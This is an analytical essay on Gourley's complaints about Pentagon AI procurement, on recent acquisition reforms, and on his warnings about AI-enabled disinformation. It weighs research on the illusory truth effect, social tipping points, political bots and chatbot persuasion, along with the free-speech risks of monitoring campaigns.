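Gourley and his critics disagree less than it seems. He complained about funding delays, duplicate security reviews and rules that favour the prime contractors, while Toh and Gledhill defend cost data and tests of whether weapons work. All three want more competition: Gourley wanted small companies to have a fair chance, and Toh and Gledhill worry that the military is buying more and more AI without considering a second supplier. Dumbacher and colleagues warn that reform will fail if newer companies adopt the primes' bad habits.

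Each of Gourley's proposals would have helped Primer, but others support his main complaint. Dumbacher and colleagues report that the parties broadly agree the system needs an overhaul, and Stanley, who worked for the buyer, told Congress that older programmes had often delivered technology that was "obsolete upon arrival". Gourley's claim that the best product often loses has less support. A losing bidder would be expected to say this, and he gave no example.

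### What has changed since 2022

In November 2025 Hegseth announced a broad reform of acquisition. Senior officials now oversee groups of programmes and can move money from a failing programme to one that works, which could shorten the wait for a new budget. The reform also favours having at least two suppliers and requires offices to use faster contracts. In January 2026 he issued an AI Acceleration Strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief reported that the budget did not follow the strategy.

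Stanley told Congress in May that his office had cut the time to award an "other transaction" from years to as little as 45 days. The Army used this type of contract for its headset. Stanley did not mention FedRAMP or ATOs, and if a 12-month security review follows a 45-day contract, most of the delay remains. Michael said another programme had spent more than $800 million in a year on 32 projects to get new technology into use. That averages about $25 million per project, enough to keep a small company in business.

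China also appears to buy quickly. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many set short deadlines for development, and the Georgetown University researchers described the result as fast and fairly cheap experimentation, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. In CSET's online summary of the study, they treat this as a reason for the United States to reform its own buying. Their evidence for China's speed is much better than Gourley's, but the requests show only what the PLA wanted and when, not whether suppliers delivered it or whether it worked. The researchers also think faster buying will not be enough unless commanders understand AI's limits and can trust it.

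### Has faster buying led to better use?

Faster buying has shortened some contracts and given many more people access to AI. There is much less evidence that it has made the military better at using AI.

Stanley said that in the war with Iran, the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks, and had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. He gave no figures for mistaken strikes or civilian deaths, so his numbers don't show how accurate the strikes were. He traced the success to years of work since 2017, in which engineers sat with military users and rebuilt the tools around the way those users made decisions. It did not come from the new contracts. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, describe a command system that the Pentagon built before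 Hegseth's reforms, which worked in basic form after 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. Both are former Pentagon officials, and Plumb had run the office that built the system.

The GenAI.mil platform is a better test of recent buying. Michael said an Army corps had used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a job that had historically taken six to nine months. He did not say how good the order was. He said the platform had drawn more than 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts in five months. Stanley, testifying to the same subcommittee on the same day, said it had more than 1.2 million users. On Michael's figures, the average user typed about two prompts a week, although many will have joined partway through.

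Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's main obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a tool that people trust in operations. Some staff encounter that gap in their own work. In September 2026 one official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official could not build AI agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox, although Stanley had said in May that the platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents. A faster contract would not remove these limits on what the software may do on a military network.

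## His warnings about AI in information warfare

Gourley expected an enemy to attack a country's willingness to fight before anything else. Without that willingness, buying weapons faster does not help. On Tech'ed Up, he said that a country with weaker armed forces would try to persuade its opponent that there was no need to fight, or that the real fight was at home. If it succeeded, the opponent would not use its better weapons.

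Gourley said that if he were running such a campaign for the Chinese government, he would exploit divisions among Americans and the idea that technology companies don't do defence. He said China had progressed from reusing spam bots in Hong Kong to sophisticated campaigns in South America, but he did not say whether either had changed anyone's mind.

The PLA is interested in the idea. A 2022 Pentagon report, quoted by the Washington think tank CSIS, said the PLA was exploring "cognitive control operations" as part of its plans for AI. *The Influence Machine*, a paper from AUSA, an association that supports the US Army, warned that automated systems would be able to monitor and affect tens of thousands of people at once. These are ambitions and forecasts, and they don't show whether the method works.

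### Markets, Ukraine and Taiwan

One of Gourley's examples was the hacking of the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013. The hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell at once. They recovered within minutes, after the agency and the White House denied the report. The episode shows that a single false message can make people, or their trading software, act. But the hackers were posting from a trusted news agency's account, which anonymous bots cannot do so easily, and the correction worked almost immediately.

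Gourley's second example was Ukraine, which he said would not exist today if President Zelensky had not persuaded Ukrainians to come back and fight. Some of the stories that raised morale were untrue. Ukraine's air force admitted in April 2022 that the "Ghost of Kyiv", a pilot who had supposedly shot down several Russian jets, was a legend. It is hard to say how much such stories mattered, since the invasion itself also gave Ukrainians a reason to fight.

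He also thought China was running a worldwide information operation to undermine the idea that Taiwan could be a country in its own right. If other governments saw an invasion as China's internal affair, fewer might help Taiwan. But China also argues this openly through its diplomats, and governments have trade and security reasons to agree, so their agreement is poor evidence that covert messages work.

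### Why a message might stick

Gourley says that the first message people hear on a new subject tends to stick, and that repetition makes it more believable. He says people trust a message more if it seems to come from independent sources or from friends, and that once 25 per cent of a group is committed to an idea, the rest can follow.

Most of this resembles what others had written about Russia. RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016) described a strategy of creating first impressions, which tend to last, and then repeating them, and added that several sources are more persuasive than one. On the influence of friends, IE University's *The firehose of falsehood effect and how to extinguish it* refers to experiments in which people found messages more convincing when the sender seemed similar to them.

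The research on first messages is mixed. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, some studies find that the first of two opposing opinions has more influence, and others find that the last one does. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* examines the advice to state the fact before the myth and concludes that the format of a correction doesn't matter much.

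There is much better evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer. In a typical experiment, people read a set of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate how true those statements and some new ones seem. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements were rated 0.37 standard deviations higher, after correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect.

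Prior knowledge only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer even when they contradict what people already know, and after a delay of up to a month. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports an effect on people who accept the science. But a slight increase in how true people rate a statement doesn't show that repetition could lead them to refuse to defend an ally.

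### What the 25 per cent experiment found

The 25 per cent figure matches an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Players earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. They could see only their own partner's choices, but every group soon settled on a single name.

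The researchers then added people instructed to use the same new name every time. In the five groups where this committed minority was below 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was 25 per cent or more, most of the others switched. Minorities of 25 to 27 per cent won over between 72 and 100 per cent of them.

The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In a group of 24 people, that gap is one person, so the experiment could not locate the threshold very precisely. Centola and colleagues stressed that they did not expect the 25 per cent figure to be universal. In their model, the threshold falls when people remember fewer past encounters.

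Other estimates of the share of a group needed to tip a convention vary widely. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the usual share at 20 to 30 per cent, though this depends on who meets whom and what they remember. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found that a very small minority could be enough in a model where people talk in groups. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the participants were AI models, and the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model.

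Gourley's argument doesn't quite require a foreign government to recruit a quarter of the United States, about 85 million people, which none could do. The players in the experiment never saw how big their group was and only noticed how often their partners used the new name. This suggests that fake accounts might have the same effect if they supplied a quarter of what people see on a subject. Centola and colleagues suggested applying their findings to China's "50 cent" commenters.

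The bigger difficulty is that the players did not care which name won, whereas citizens do care about war, parties and countries. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues tested this around the 2020 American election in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022). Groups of only Republicans or only Democrats played a similar matching game with two options. Once a group had settled on one, the researchers paid a random subset of players to prefer the other.

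When the options were the symbols @ and #, the change spread well beyond the paid players, reaching on average 69 per cent of the maximum possible spread. With pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden, and the same money at stake, there was no evidence that it spread beyond the paid players. Some players switched and others refused, so they kept losing money by failing to match.

*Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* shows that, in its model, once a large enough group is committed to one opinion, rival opinions gain support only gradually and there is no tipping point. Both findings make it less likely that Americans would suddenly change their minds on a question such as defending Taiwan. But an attacker who only wants Americans to disagree with each other might be satisfied with the result of the Trump and Biden game.

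### Detecting campaigns instead of judging truth

Gourley set out his defence against disinformation on the podcast Pulse of AI (2021), and Primer summarised it in *What Exactly is AI's Role in Disinformation?* He said that Western democracies depend on a shared idea of what is true, but that "absolute truth is a fallacy" because science keeps discovering new things. He therefore argued that software should look for organised attempts to influence people rather than try to judge what is true.

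This approach also covers campaigns that contain no lies. Gourley argues that a true story can mislead through sheer volume. If a foreign government flooded social media with accurate reports of crimes by refugees, every report would pass a fact-check, but readers would think such crimes were far more common than they are.

The software he wanted would watch the news and social media continuously. When a new claim appeared, it would trace where the claim began, who was making it and how other accounts were amplifying it. Speed was essential because false material takes little effort to produce but a long time to check by hand. In 2021 he admitted that the technology was "a long way" from catching campaigns early enough. He also thought citizens had a duty to keep a healthy "information diet".

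Early warning would fit the advice in a paper on Russian propaganda, summarised by Russia Matters, to warn people in advance or reach them first with the truth instead of refuting a falsehood later. But following that advice requires knowing what is true, as does using the best-supported kind of label. Ye and colleagues report that marking a statement plainly as false removed the effect of repetition, whereas labelling it as disputed by fact-checkers had little impact. A warning about the source may help only if people still remember it when they judge the claim. Gourley's software could find a campaign without judging whether its claims are true, but undoing the campaign's effects may be impossible without that judgment.

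Gourley believed that democracies were at a large disadvantage because autocratic governments control what their people see. Ukraine, one of his own examples, partly counters this, as a democracy that told its story well. He did not want democracies to copy autocracies. "We shouldn't control information", he said, because democracy depends on open debate. Instead, he called for monitoring of foreign campaigns and for social networks to take down bot networks quickly.

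Gourley also praised the House Intelligence Committee's July 2022 intelligence authorization bill as "incredibly forward-looking". He liked its attention to Chinese activities in Central and South America and the Caribbean, and to China's help with Russian information operations. The bill matched his view that the United States should monitor the information reaching its neighbours and allies as well as its own population.

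### Did bots take control of elections?

In an article he wrote for Wired in late 2014, Gourley predicted that bots would control elections. He was right that they would spread. DemTech's *5 Countries That Use Bots to Spread Political Propaganda* (2015) quotes the researcher Samuel Woolley as saying that more than 40 countries had deployed political bots that year. Woolley's team had logged over 100 cases, in some of which the bots only inflated a politician's follower count.

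There is much less evidence of control. The best-known campaign, Russia's in the 2016 American election, relied heavily on people. The Internet Research Agency, which ran it, had employed 400 to 500 staff a year earlier. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) compared the survey answers of almost 1,500 American Twitter users with the agency's posts in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and many of them were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. They studied only Twitter, so there may have been effects elsewhere.

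In 2021, Gourley warned about a newer technology, machines that write personalised messages as well as people do and at very low cost. States have adopted it. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that were using its models. It said none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by doing so. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the earlier ones.

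Conversation is more persuasive. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had American voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that more than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later. These effects are large enough to matter in a close election. But the participants had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot their attention, while a social media campaign has to attract people's attention first.

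Simpler methods did worse in a real online community. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave awards to users of the discussion site Reddit from two accounts, one that looked human and one that was openly a bot. Across 2,442 cases, including some with no award, the awards did not increase posting. Users who heard from the bot that they had won a lottery posted less. The experiment tested encouragement, not politics, and Oda and colleagues warn that users may be less resistant to programs that simulate human conversation.

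AI accounts don't necessarily divide people. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed participants in networks of 25, where they chose and revised statements on a polarising topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human ones. The findings are preliminary, and the study didn't test an organised campaign by one side.

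Gourley's warning has become more plausible because AI can now change some people's political views in conversation, but his prediction about elections has not come true.

### False alarms and free speech

Kazemi (2019) argued in *The bot scare* that alarm about foreign bots rested on "flimsy data". Much of the press coverage relied on Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that followed 600 Twitter accounts without disclosing the accounts or how many belonged to real people. Its communications director said that bots were only a small part of the network, and that headlines about what "Russian bots" were pushing were inaccurate. Kazemi wrote before AI could produce fluent political argument on demand, so his essay is more useful for understanding the mistakes of 2018 than the present danger.

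Detection tools can mislabel ordinary users as bots. Kazemi describes an Oregon newspaper that used one to report that 63 per cent of the governor's Twitter followers were fake. The same tool rated 42 per cent of the newspaper's own followers as fake. Even an accurate detector can flag many real people when bots are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of accounts are bots, and the software catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of real people. Half of the accounts it flags will belong to real people.

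Gourley could answer that his software looks for networks rather than single accounts, and that accounts acting together are harder to mistake for ordinary users. But political parties, charities and trade unions also organise people to repeat a message, so someone still has to decide which campaigns are illegitimate. A sensible test would be whether the organisers hide who they are, which would cover the bot networks Gourley wanted to remove.

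The case is harder when citizens sincerely repeat a message that a foreign government is also spreading. Gourley expected China to promote the idea that technology companies should stay out of defence. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven already held a similar view, for reasons of their own. A government agency that tracked this message would also be monitoring Americans' dissent about their own military, and people who knew it was watching might speak less freely.

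Gourley replies that he wants to find the manipulators and leave ideas alone, and wants social networks, not the government, to remove the bots. That would limit the danger but not remove it, because governments can pressure companies, and monitoring can discourage people from speaking even if nobody deletes a post. His company also sold this kind of monitoring. Primer Command, which it advertises beside his testimony, follows narratives across the news and social media.
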